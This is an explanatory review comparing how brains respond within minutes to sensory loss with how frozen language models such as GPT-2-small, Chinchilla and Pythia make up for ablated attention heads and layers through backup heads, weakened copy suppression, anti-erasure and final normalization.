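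A more direct test is to block inhibition and leave the input alone. Kimberle Jacobs and John Donoghue did this in 1991 in the motor cortex of rats, where electrical stimulation of one area moves the forelimb and stimulation of the area beside it moves the whiskers. While a drug blocked inhibition in the forelimb area, stimulating the whisker area moved the forelimb too. The two areas were evidently already connected, but inhibition had hidden the connection's effect. *Excitatory neurons are more disinhibited than inhibitory neurons by chloride dysregulation* reports a similar result in spinal cord neurons that respond to touch. Their receptive fields expanded when drugs weakened inhibition, in tests 10 and 30 minutes after the dose. So a loss of inhibition is enough to unmask latent inputs. That this also happens after an amputation is an inference, though a reasonable one given the speed.

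### Cortex, thalamus or brainstem?

Touch signals pass through the brainstem and the thalamus before they reach the cortex. A cortical neuron might respond to a new area of skin because inhibition around it has fallen, or because the thalamus is sending it different signals. In *Induction of immediate spatiotemporal changes in thalamic networks by peripheral block*, Nicolelis, Lin and colleagues (1993) recorded from many neurons at once in the thalamus of rats and saw immediate changes when they blocked input from the skin. In *Immediate and simultaneous sensory reorganization at cortical and subcortical levels*, Faggin, Nguyen and Nicolelis (1997) recorded from the cortex and structures below it at the same time, under local anaesthesia. They found new responses at both levels and concluded that sensory loss triggers reorganization across the whole system.

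When several levels change at once, it is unclear which one is the cause, so Kambi and colleagues (2014) inactivated one level at a time. Their monkeys had long-standing damage to the dorsal columns, the spinal pathway that carries touch from the hand, and the hand area of the cortex had come to respond to the face. When they inactivated the brainstem nucleus that normally relays touch from the hand, the hand area stopped responding to the face. De Oliveira and Miranda (2014) point out in *Are the mechanisms driving somatosensory reorganization cortical or subcortical?* that this contradicts the view that mechanisms within the cortex drive at least part of the change.

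These monkeys had lived with their injuries for a long time, so the experiment does not establish what happens in the first few minutes after an injury. It does show that a new cortical response can originate well below the cortex. Recordings from the cortex alone, including those in flying foxes, can show that a response is new but not where the unmasking took place.

### A numb finger in people

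Wesselink, Sanders and colleagues (2022), in *Malleability of the cortical hand map following a finger nerve block*, looked for rapid takeover in healthy volunteers. They used high-resolution MRI to scan each person's brain in two sessions, one with the right index finger numbed by an anaesthetic injection and one without the injection. The injection worked. Volunteers' accuracy at judging the orientation of a grating by touch fell from 98% to 53%, roughly chance, with the index finger, but stayed above 90% with the middle finger. Touching the numb finger no longer activated the patch of cortex that normally responded most strongly to it.

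Studies of amputation have typically assigned each point in the cortex to whichever body part activates it most. An amputated finger can't be touched, so this method automatically assigns its territory to the neighbouring fingers. Wesselink and colleagues could still touch the numb index finger, and they also simulated an amputation by deleting that finger's data from the normal session. In each case, they measured how much of the index finger's patch was assigned to the thumb and middle finger.

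| Maps compared | Change in the neighbours' share |
|---|---|
| Normal session with all five fingers, numb session without the index finger | Clear increase |
| Normal session with all five fingers, normal session without the index finger | Clear increase |
| Both sessions without the index finger | No significant change |
| Both sessions with all five fingers | Slight increase, just short of significance |

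The first comparison is the traditional one, and it reproduces the traditional result. The second produces the same "invasion" without anaesthetic. The patch also did not respond more strongly to touches on the thumb or middle finger when the index finger was numb. Most of the apparent takeover came from weaker responses to these fingers that were present before the loss and so, strictly speaking, were never masked. A map that shows only the finger with the strongest response at each point leaves them out.

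Selectivity (the response to the preferred finger minus the average response to the others) did fall by about 22% in the patches belonging to the other four fingers. Outside the index finger's own patch, the activity pattern for the numb finger was preserved about as well as the patterns for the other fingers. This could be partly mechanical, because touching one finger sends ripples through the skin of the whole hand, where other nerves can pick them up. Wesselink and colleagues simulated this and found that the ripples alone could not explain the result. Their model matched the data only when they lowered the gain of the whole hand area by about 25% and raised the gain of the index finger's unit by about the same proportion.

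The lower overall gain is hard to explain by lost inhibition alone. In ten volunteers, a chemical scan showed that the ratio of glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, to GABA, the main inhibitory one, had fallen across the hand area, which suggests more inhibition. The two findings can coexist, since the scan averaged over the entire hand area and could have missed a local loss of inhibition in the index finger's patch, where the model requires extra gain. Wesselink and colleagues suggest that rapid homeostatic plasticity causes both changes. If they are right, activity alone does not explain the human result, even within a few hours.

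### Does the cortex reorganize?

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, think neuroscientists have misinterpreted decades of findings that cortical maps change. They say an area has reorganized only if it receives a new input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and thereby affects behaviour. Unmasking does not meet the first condition because the latent input was already there. They accept that neurons gain responses after sensory loss, and they think unmasking explains this better than rewiring does. The flying-fox experiments are therefore compatible with their position.

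The mouse cortex has a separate cluster of cells, called a barrel, for each whisker. After a stroke destroyed one barrel, the number of neurons responding to its whisker did not rise above the original level, although researchers had expected neurons in the neighbouring barrels to switch to that whisker. Some neighbouring neurons had responded to it before the stroke, and their responses grew stronger only when the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on it.

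The most direct human evidence comes from Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*. They scanned three adults twice before a planned arm amputation and again afterwards, up to five years later in one case. Before surgery, the participants moved their fingers in the scanner. Afterwards, they tried to move the fingers of their phantom hand, which they could still feel. The activity pattern for each finger hardly changed, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.91 between scans before surgery and six months after. A classifier trained on finger movements from the scans before surgery identified phantom finger movements in each person's final scan with 67% to 90% accuracy. Earlier studies reported that lip activity spreads into the hand area after amputation, but in these participants it stayed where it was.

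This is strong evidence against wholesale takeover, because each person served as their own comparison, but much weaker evidence against unmasking. The first scan after surgery was at three months, long after the flying foxes' enlarged fields had shrunk back. Attempted movement also activates the hand area from within the brain, so some of the same neurons could have begun responding to touch elsewhere on the body even though the pattern was preserved. A scanner also cannot detect a change in a small minority of neurons.

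A study published in August 2026 did find altered maps in humans. In *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps*, Weber, Marshall and colleagues scanned 21 patients whose surgeons had repaired a severed nerve in the hand, along with 30 uninjured people. On average, the patients' brains distinguished between fingers as well as those of the uninjured people, but the pattern of which fingers produced similar activity was distorted, most clearly around the middle finger. Weber and colleagues think the cause is likely in the hand. Nothing guides regrowing fibres back to their old destinations, so a fibre that once served one finger may end up in another. The cortex then receives scrambled input through circuits that may be largely unchanged. This would reconcile their result with that of Schone and colleagues, because no fibres grow back into fingers after an amputation.

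Two of their findings fit that explanation less well. The cortex responded more strongly than normal to the repaired hand, although that hand's sense of touch was poor, and Weber and colleagues attribute this to reduced inhibition in the cortex. The map of the uninjured hand was also less typical than in the comparison group, which misrouted fibres in the repaired hand cannot directly explain. Changed habits of hand use, which nobody measured, might account for it.

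### Do the new responses restore any function?

A new response counts as compensation only if it reduces the effect of the loss. A neuron that used to respond to touch on the thumb and now responds to touch on the wrist does not bring back feeling in the thumb. It might improve the sense of touch at the wrist, but only if the rest of the brain treats its firing as a signal from the wrist. If later areas still treat it as a signal from the thumb, the new response could cause a mistaken sensation.

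There is little sign of a benefit in the first few hours. In the experiment by Wesselink and colleagues, touch in the numb finger was still poor three hours after the injection, and finer tests showed no significant difference in the sensitivity of the middle and ring fingers between the two sessions. Members of the same team had earlier found an effect on learning, which needs practice. When people trained their middle finger while the index finger was numb, more of the improvement spread to other fingers than after a sham injection.

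Over longer periods, a weak existing input can take on a real function. Makin and Krakauer describe an experiment on cats deafened eight days after birth, in which researchers cooled a region of auditory cortex that normally helps to locate sounds. The deaf cats almost entirely lost the ability to locate visual targets on the side opposite the cooled region, but the same cooling did not affect vision in hearing cats. Some neurons in this region respond to visual input in hearing cats too, but deaf cats have more of them. Because the deaf cats had been deaf since infancy, the experiment does not show that this change can happen within minutes.

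Even lasting changes in a map may matter less than they appear to. Weber and colleagues expected patients with the least typical maps to be the worst at judging where something had touched them, but found no reliable relationship. Patients with unusual maps tended to confuse one finger with another more often, but this link was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Only four patients made such errors more often than uninjured people do, so there was little variation to correlate with the maps.

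### Corrupted input to a frozen language model

A language model can also lose part of its input while all of its components keep working. Garg and Beck (2026) studied this in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* by damaging the text that models read. Their most controlled experiments used small transformers, with attention layers but no MLP layers, trained only on intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Once the models had learned to continue these sequences, Garg and Beck replaced some of the numbers, but never the last one, and checked whether the model still predicted the correct next number.

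The ten-layer model was right 94.9% of the time when zeros replaced 10% of the numbers, 67.0% when they replaced 30%, and 22.6% when they replaced 50%. The weights were frozen during these tests, but the sequences are highly redundant. A sequence that rises by 2 at each step repeats its rule many times, so the model can still find the rule when several numbers are missing.

To see where the damage mattered, Garg and Beck ran the model on a damaged sequence and replaced its internal activity, at chosen positions and layers, with activity from the intact sequence. In the first layer, replacing activity at a damaged position changed the correct number's logit about 20 times as much as replacing it at an intact position. By the fourth or fifth layer, intact positions mattered more, and in the last layers almost all the effect was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Part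 of this shift is inevitable in a transformer, because the damage starts only at the damaged positions and the prediction is read from only one. The vector at the final position is more informative. When the model succeeded, this vector pointed in nearly the same direction as it did for the intact sequence (a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction). When the model failed, the similarity dropped to about 0.40 by the last layer. In the successful cases, later layers therefore recovered something close to the normal internal state as well as the right answer.

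Five pretrained language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, showed the same general shift from damaged to intact positions, but it is harder to tell what they recovered. One test question asked which skin surface produces the most heat when someone rubs their hands. Garg and Beck replaced about half of the question with words such as "an" and "the", but left the possible answers intact, including the correct one, "dry palms". A model could choose it from general knowledge without reconstructing the question. Pretraining text also contains plenty of misspelled and garbled passages, so the models may have learned some of their tolerance from it.

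After further training on sequences with half of their numbers corrupted, the small model stayed at or above 50% accuracy until 90% of the numbers were corrupted. Before this training, it did so only until 40% were corrupted. It lost almost no accuracy on intact sequences. The improvement came from changed weights, so it corresponds to plasticity rather than fast compensation.

Sensory loss and text corruption both disrupt the input and leave the network intact, but the mechanisms of compensation may have little in common. Garg and Beck did not identify any latent input that the corruption released, and ordinary attention to the remaining numbers can explain the model's success. The model also often recovers the correct answer, whereas a neuron that has lost its input from the thumb only responds to other skin.

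In ablation, by contrast, the text is complete but part of the computation is missing. Garg and Beck combined the two by disrupting attention heads while the model read corrupted sequences. One layer at a time, across all ten layers, they made all eight heads attend equally to every available position. At 30% corruption, average accuracy was 65.0%, compared with 67.0% when the heads worked normally, so recovery did not depend heavily on where any single layer attended. The heads still passed on an average of the information from those positions, so this intervention is milder than replacing their output with zeros.

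The usual measure of self-repair does not apply to corrupted text either, because a number early in a sequence has no direct effect on the prediction at the end. It can affect that prediction only through attention heads, so its influence depends entirely on how later parts of the model respond.

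## How do later parts of a frozen language model make up for a removed part?

Later parts of a frozen model make up for an ablation in two main ways. Some attention heads raise the correct answer's logit more than they did before, and other components that normally lower that logit lower it less. The compensation is usually partial, and its size varies with the component, the prompt and the model.

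### How GPT-2-small picks the right name

The earliest known example comes from indirect object identification, the task of completing the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2-small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, solves the task. A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. GPT-2-small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong name in 99.3% of sentences built from 15 templates, and the difference averaged 3.56 across all sentences.

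To find the heads that act directly on the answer, Wang and colleagues tested one head at a time. They replaced what the head sent to the logits with what it sent for a matching sentence containing three unrelated names, and kept the other heads unchanged. The margin dropped sharply for three heads, which they named name movers because these heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The margin rose for two other heads, called "negative name movers", which normally lower the logit of the name they attend to. Heads earlier in the model detect that "John" occurs twice and shift the name movers' attention away from it. The full circuit has 26 heads.

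Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had found every head with this job. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but unrelated names. The average kept the information that a name should come next, but not which name. The margin fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search in the damaged model, they found other heads that directly affected the answer, and they called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

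These eight backup heads varied in how they behaved in the undamaged model. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one copied the subject of the clause. We wouldn't expect a head that normally copies "John" to replace one that copies "Mary", so the backups' behaviour before the damage only partly predicted their behaviour after it.

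### What the backup heads contribute

When Gong and colleagues replaced the outputs of the same three heads with zeros, the margin fell 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, about twice the drop Wang and colleagues found. The studies used different replacement values, and Gong and colleagues drew their prompts from a single sentence pattern, so neither percentage is a fixed property of the model. In both studies, most of the margin remained.

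The eight backups were already active in the undamaged model, where together they contributed +0.57 directly to the margin. After the ablation they contributed +1.68, about three times as much. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers in stages, the backups' contribution grew as more name movers were removed, while that of randomly chosen heads hardly changed.

A larger direct contribution doesn't prove that the backups protect the answer, because something else might cancel it. Gong and colleagues tested this by ablating the name movers and freezing the backups, holding their outputs at the values from the undamaged run. The margin fell by a further 0.57 (which matches the backups' original contribution only by coincidence), so the backups' response does preserve part of the margin. The loss is only about half of the 1.11 by which their direct contribution had grown. One likely reason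 is that the negative name movers lower "Mary" less when the backups support it less, which would offset part of the loss.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained the backups' response by calculating from the model's weights how the name movers' output affects attention in later heads. When the name movers copy a name, the backups attend to that name less. Ablating the name movers removes this influence, so the backups attend to "Mary" more. Because the backups copy what they attend to, they then write more of "Mary" to the output.

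Rushing and Nanda produced the same change by instead giving the backups the residual stream from before the name movers had acted. The backups then began to move names. They also sometimes move names on ordinary text, with nothing ablated. "Backup" therefore describes how these heads behave on one task, and elsewhere they may be the heads that normally supply the answer.

### Heads that suppress the current prediction

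The two negative name movers also help to preserve the margin, although they work against the right answer. McDougall and colleagues studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on a large sample of web text. Its main role is copy suppression, which lowers the logit of a word that the model is about to repeat. Given the words "All's fair in love and", the process runs like this:

1. Earlier layers predict "love", because it has already appeared in the text.
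2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

McDougall and colleagues found this pattern in the head's weights. In a simplified setting where the head attends to a single token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most for 84.7% of the model's vocabulary. They also calculated which token the head would attend to most when the model was predicting a given token, and for 95.7% of the vocabulary it was the predicted token itself. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

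In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers make "Mary" the leading prediction. The two negative heads attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, but not enough to change the model's answer. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" weakens, so the negative heads lower its logit less. The margin ends up higher than it would if they had lowered the logit by the same amount as before.

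| Type of head | With the name movers intact | After their ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends strongly to "Mary" and lowers its logit | Attends to "Mary" less and lowers its logit less |
| Backup | Attends less to "Mary" | Attends to "Mary" more and raises its logit more |

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the self-repair came from the two negative heads. They compared each later head's direct contribution to the margin before and after the ablation, then divided the change in the two negative heads by the summed change in all the later heads, which gave 39%. Some heads' changes may cancel others' in that sum, so 39% is a share of the net repair on this one task.

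Copy suppression doesn't explain how the backup heads respond. McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the name movers' output that points directly towards the logit for "Mary". This should have activated the backups if they responded to the weaker prediction, but most barely changed their contribution. They must respond to something else in the name movers' output, but McDougall and colleagues did not identify it. Even the negative heads depended only partly on the direction that represents the predicted word.

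Negative heads can also compensate for each other. When the negative head in layer 10 suppresses a word, it leaves less for the one in layer 11 to suppress. Ablating the earlier head leaves the word more strongly predicted, and the later head often suppresses it more. This compensation lowers the word's logit, counteracting the increase caused by the ablation.

### The Hydra effect in a larger model

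GPT-2-small has 124 million parameters, and choosing between two names is a narrow task. McGrath and colleagues looked for compensation in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they applied resample ablation to each attention and MLP layer in turn. They measured how each ablation changed every later layer's direct effect on the logit of the token that the undamaged model ranked highest.

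In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and the direct effect of attention layer 20 greatly increased, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. They named this increase the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster whose severed heads grow back. Many of the later MLP layers normally lowered the top token's logit, which they call erasure, but lowered it less after the ablation. The model was trained without dropout, the random disabling of units that Wang and colleagues had suggested as the cause of backup behaviour.

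McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and plotted the sum against the ablated layer's original direct effect, with one point for each prompt. If compensation were complete, the points would lie on a line with a slope of one. The slope was below one for every layer past the thirteenth. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a middle layer that contributed 2 logits on a prompt would therefore lower the logit by about 0.6.

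Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. This percentage measures how well the direct effect predicts compensation, not how much of the loss the model makes up. If the model always restored exactly a tenth of the loss, the figure would be 100%.

The source of the compensation also shifted with depth. Later attention layers contributed much more when McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers. By layer 22, the MLP response was the better predictor of the compensation, and at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers that erased less. Several attention layers still follow layer 23, so the shift was not simply due to a lack of later attention layers. The name "Hydra effect" is therefore misleading for the layer with the most regular compensation, because hardly any attention layer increased its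 contribution to replace the missing one.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads instead of all the heads in a layer at once, and they used general text instead of factual prompts, which are a small part of what language models process. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, in most cases on a million tokens of The Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. A head usually matters for only a few tokens, so for much of the analysis they kept only the 2% of tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest.

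Self-repair occurred in every model family and for many heads in later layers. It was partial on average, so ablating one of these heads lowered the correct token's logit, but by less than the head's direct effect.

These averages hide very large differences between tokens. The loss of the same head could be almost fully repaired on one token and not at all on another. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it. Some heads with substantial direct effects, such as head 14 in layer 20 of Pythia-410M, showed no clear relationship between the direct effect and the damage from ablation. Rushing and Nanda had expected single heads to give cleaner results than whole layers, since removing one head is a smaller disturbance.

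McGrath and colleagues found that later layers restored an average of 70% of what was missing after a whole layer was removed, on one kind of prompt in one model. This is therefore not a general rule, and someone who ablates a single head on a few sentences could see anything from no compensation to more than full compensation.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In that model, the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel, so no head or MLP layer comes after these heads. Only the final normalization can change in response to their removal, and it may make up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

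### Anti-erasure

Erasure can make a model appear to compensate well for an ablation when nothing has replaced the missing part. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit, and a later component that takes its output as input adds −0.7x, so together they contribute 0.3x. If a researcher replaces the early component's output with zeros, the later one has nothing to cancel, and its contribution also drops to zero. The logit falls by 0.3x, although the early component's direct effect falls by x. The usual formula subtracts the change in direct effect from the change in the logit, so self-repair is −0.3x − (−x) = 0.7x.

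This is anti-erasure. Compare it with a case in which a true backup supplies 0.7x after the ablation:

| Case | Early component | Later component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-erasure, before ablation | x | −0.7x | 0.3x |
| Anti-erasure, after ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, before ablation | x | 0 | x |
| Backup, after ablation | 0 | 0.7x | 0.7x |

In both cases the logit falls by 0.3x and self-repair is 0.7x, but only the backup keeps any of the original signal in the output. Because total self-repair is the same, telling the cases apart requires measuring the later component's contribution before and after the ablation.

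Anti-erasure also requires the later component to depend on the earlier one. If both instead respond to something else in the model, the later component still adds −0.7x after the ablation. The sum then falls from 0.3x to −0.7x, a loss of the full x, so there is no self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda looked for anti-erasure in individual MLP neurons. They ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M and selected the tokens on which that MLP layer compensated most. For each token, they found the neuron that contributed most to the repair. In most cases, this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised the logit, so measuring whole layers would not have revealed this.

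A few neurons can provide much of the compensation. In the final MLP layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, Rushing and Nanda ranked the neurons by how much they compensated for the loss of one head. On more than 40% of the selected tokens, the top neuron alone compensated for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. The neurons that compensated most varied from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

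Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the final layer barely change, while the remaining 40% change a little in both directions and largely cancel out. The combined repair from the strongest few neurons can therefore exceed the layer's total repair, because many small losses elsewhere offset part of it. A list of the top anti-erasure neurons thus shows only part of the layer's response.

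### Less repair in larger models

The first studies did not establish how much of the repair comes from each mechanism, or whether the mix changes as models grow. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* uses the task with two names and starts with the direct contribution lost when researchers ablate heads that retrieve the right name. It then divides the repair into weaker copy suppression, the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and a small remainder from the final normalization.

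GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2-small, made up 0.97 logits after losing its ten strongest retrieval heads. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32 of this, and the other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51. In ablations of twenty or more heads, the other components supplied at least twice as much as weaker copy suppression did. Suppression can't fall much below zero, so weakening it can restore only about as much as the heads were subtracting before the ablation, which was 0.41 logits in this model.

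The same work compares six Pythia models that trained on the same data in the same order. When the smallest, with 410 million parameters, lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution, its margin ended slightly higher than before. The largest, with 12 billion parameters, restored only about 0.12 of the same 0.5-logit loss. Copy suppression normally lowered the margin by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest had much less suppression to release.

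Freezing the responding heads shows how much they compensate for the removed part. For the table below, the researchers removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each model and measured how far the margin fell.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss with later heads free to respond | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
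| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The negative loss means the small model's margin rose. Freezing its backups made little difference while the suppressors could still respond, but when both were frozen, most of the damage reached the output. In the large model, freezing the backups lowered the margin by another 0.30 logits, although the net direct response of all its later attention heads was only 0.07. Some heads in the large model therefore protect the answer. Opposing changes in other heads may cancel much of their contribution, but nobody has tested this explanation.

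Repair also declined with model size when the researchers damaged the retrieval heads by storing their weights at very low precision instead of removing the heads. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between.

These results make it risky to generalize from GPT-2-small, but size is not the only influence on how much a model compensates. Pythia-6.9B restored about a third of the lost contribution on this task, whereas the similarly sized Chinchilla model restored about 70% on factual prompts. The two experiments differed in task, model and amount removed, so we can't tell which difference was responsible.

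Later work has also questioned whether backups take over only after damage. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten of the heads in the indirect-object circuit with their own method, and found that seven were already opposing the name movers' signal before any ablation.

### Repair that direct effects cannot show

Most of these measurements are of direct effects on the next token, so they can miss compensation for a head that works through other heads, such as one that detects the repeated "John". If another head supplied the same information after that head was removed, the direct effects of the name movers would stay about the same, and the compensating head would not stand out.

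Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation of their work. Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that direct effects become a less reliable measure with distance from the output, which is why researchers had found compensating components only in late layers. If they are right, self-repair appears concentrated near the output at least partly because of how it was measured.

A logit can also recover while other losses remain. When attention layer 20 compensated for layer 18 in the Chinchilla model, McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether layer 20 had replaced anything besides layer 18's contribution to the logit for "baseball". Layer 18 might also have supplied facts about Honus Wagner that later computations needed.

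Freezing a responding head avoids part of this problem. If everything after the frozen head can still respond, the extra loss includes any compensation the head provided through later components. Gong and colleagues used this measure after removing either heads from earlier stages of the indirect-object circuit or heads that continue repeated sequences. They compared it with their conditional co-ablation score, which measures how much more ablating a head matters once the other heads are gone. The two measures agreed in direction in 11 of 12 tests, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12. Rushing and Nanda had the informal impression that heads that continue repeated sequences are not repaired at all. The evidence for compensation is therefore much weaker in these earlier stages than for the name movers.

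All of these experiments measure single-token predictions. In a longer answer, each token becomes input for the next, so a small loss that later layers fail to restore could grow as the model writes. Compensation could also limit the damage at every step. These experiments do not show which happens.

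## How much does normalization restore by itself?

Normalization divides a signal by a measure of the total activity around it. If part of a network goes missing, that total usually falls, so the remaining signals get larger. This happens immediately and without changing any connections, so it can act as fast compensation. In language models, the best-known estimate is that the final normalization restores around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect. Other estimates are lower, mainly because they measure something else. The final normalization restores only the size of signals, not lost information.

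### Division in the visual cortex

Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges of particular orientations. An early model treated the simpler neurons as linear filters, which add up the light in some parts of their receptive fields and subtract the light in others. A linear filter's response doubles when the contrast doubles, but real neurons' responses level off. A pattern that doesn't excite a neuron by itself can also weaken the neuron's response to a pattern that does. *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex* (Heeger, 1992) modified the model so that the cells inhibit one another, which normalizes their responses for contrast. The new model explained considerably more of the published recordings.

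In its usual form, divisive normalization follows this equation:

response = drive² / (constant² + sum of all squared drives)

A neuron's drive is the response its input would produce without normalization. The sum covers a pool of neurons that includes the neuron itself, and the constant sets how strong the drives must be before responses level off.

Suppose two neurons have drives of 6 and 8, and the constant is 5. The first neuron's response is 36/(25 + 36 + 64), or 0.29, and the second's is 0.51. Doubling the contrast doubles both drives, but the responses rise only to 0.34 and 0.60. Their ratio stays the same, so the pair can still signal the orientation of an edge at any contrast.

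If the second drive disappears, the first neuron's response becomes 36/(25 + 36), or 0.59, twice what it was before. In the balanced networks of Barrett and colleagues, the surviving neurons also fire more after a neuron dies, but there the inhibition between two neurons depends on what each contributes to the readout, so the survivors can restore the missing signal. Normalization divides by a shared total, so the first neuron's response doubles no matter what the second one represented, and a downstream area might register a stronger edge when the scene has not changed.

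Whether a neuron's death lowers the other neurons' divisor depends on the circuit behind normalization, which is still uncertain. If cortical neurons supply the inhibition, directly or through inhibitory cells that pool their activity, a death reduces the total inhibition. But some of the suppression may come from incoming synapses that weaken briefly during strong input, or from signals that have already levelled off in the thalamus, and then the divisor might hardly change. There may also be more than one circuit. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* reports that normalization differs in spatial scale, tuning and timing between the layers of the macaque visual cortex.

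Cortical normalization is fast but not instantaneous. In the model that Heeger (1993) describes, cells fire a burst when a stimulus appears and take some time to become fully normalized. The burst is shorter at high contrast.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

In the models discussed here, each attention and MLP layer normalizes the residual stream before using it, and the model normalizes the stream once more before the unembedding. The two common methods are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write LayerNorm like this, for each number x in the vector at one position:

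normalized x = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the numbers in the vector, and σ is their standard deviation. γ and β are a scale and a shift for each place in the vector, learned in training and frozen during testing. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square. Both divisors are proportional to the length of the vector, which for LayerNorm is measured after subtracting the mean.

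The model recalculates this divisor for every input, so the divisor can change after an ablation even though no weight has changed. Batch normalization, a method common in image networks, instead uses averages collected in training when the network is tested, so its divisor stays the same whatever a researcher removes.

Rushing and Nanda ablated an attention head and froze the output of everything after it, except for the normalization factor. The change in normalization alone restored a substantial part of the lost logit. They had expected attention heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair.

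### A worked example

Suppose an attention head writes 3 units towards the correct answer, and the rest of the model writes another 3 towards the answer and 8 at right angles to it. The residual stream then has 6 units towards the answer and 8 at right angles, so its length is 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, normalization in this example divides by the stream's length.

| State of the model | Towards answer | Elsewhere | Divisor | Normalized answer signal | Normalized signal elsewhere |
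|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Head removed, divisor frozen | 3 | 8 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Head removed, divisor recalculated | 3 | 8 | 8.54 | 0.35 | 0.94 |

Removing the head lowers the answer signal by 0.25 instead of the expected 0.30. The smaller normalization divisor restores the other 0.05, or 17% of the expected loss, with no compensation from later heads or MLP layers.

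Rushing and Nanda derive a formula that splits the change in the logit into two parts. It applies when nothing but the final normalization responds to the ablation:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. The first part is the amplification of the existing logit, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution, which the smaller divisor also amplifies. In the example, S/S′ is 1.17, so the first part is 0.17 × 0.60, or +0.10, and the second is 1.17 × (−0.30), or −0.35. Together they give the fall of 0.25.

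Subtracting the change in direct effect gives the self-repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (original logit + change in direct effect)

The second bracket contains what the rest of the model still contributes to the logit. If two heads have the same direct effect and the same influence on the divisor, normalization restores more for the one whose answer the rest of the model also contributes to. It restores nothing if the rest of the model contributes nothing to the answer.

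### Size and confidence, but not information

The final normalization multiplies everything in the stream by the same factor, so it can't favour the correct answer. In the example, the signal elsewhere also grew, from 0.80 to 0.94. The ratio of the two signals was 3 to 8 after the ablation, and the smaller divisor doesn't change it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes this dynamic as zero-sum. In the example, the squares of the two normalized signals always add up to 1, so one can grow only if the other shrinks.

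If the 8 units elsewhere pointed towards a wrong answer, normalization would increase that answer's lead from 0.50 with the frozen divisor to 0.59 with the recalculated one. Someone who measured only the correct answer's logit would see partial repair, even though the model had become more confident in the wrong answer. When the correct answer still leads after the ablation, as "Mary" does in GPT-2-small, a smaller divisor increases its lead instead. So if an ablation changes the model's answer, the final normalization can't change it back.

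LayerNorm is a small exception. Its shift β adds to each logit a constant that the divisor doesn't affect, so two nearly tied tokens could swap places. RMSNorm usually has no shift, so it leaves the ranking unchanged.

The final normalization can compensate only for changes in the length of the residual stream. If damage halved every contribution to the final stream, the divisor would halve too, and the logits would be almost unchanged. Ablating one head usually also changes the stream's direction, which normalization can't correct.

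Some neurons in GPT-2 may control the model's confidence by writing in directions that hardly affect any logit directly but change the divisor. Adding 6 units in such a direction to the intact stream in the example would raise its length from 10 to 11.7 and shrink every logit by 14%, without changing their ranking. Baroni and colleagues found that these "confidence neurons" were inactive in versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm, which fits this explanation.

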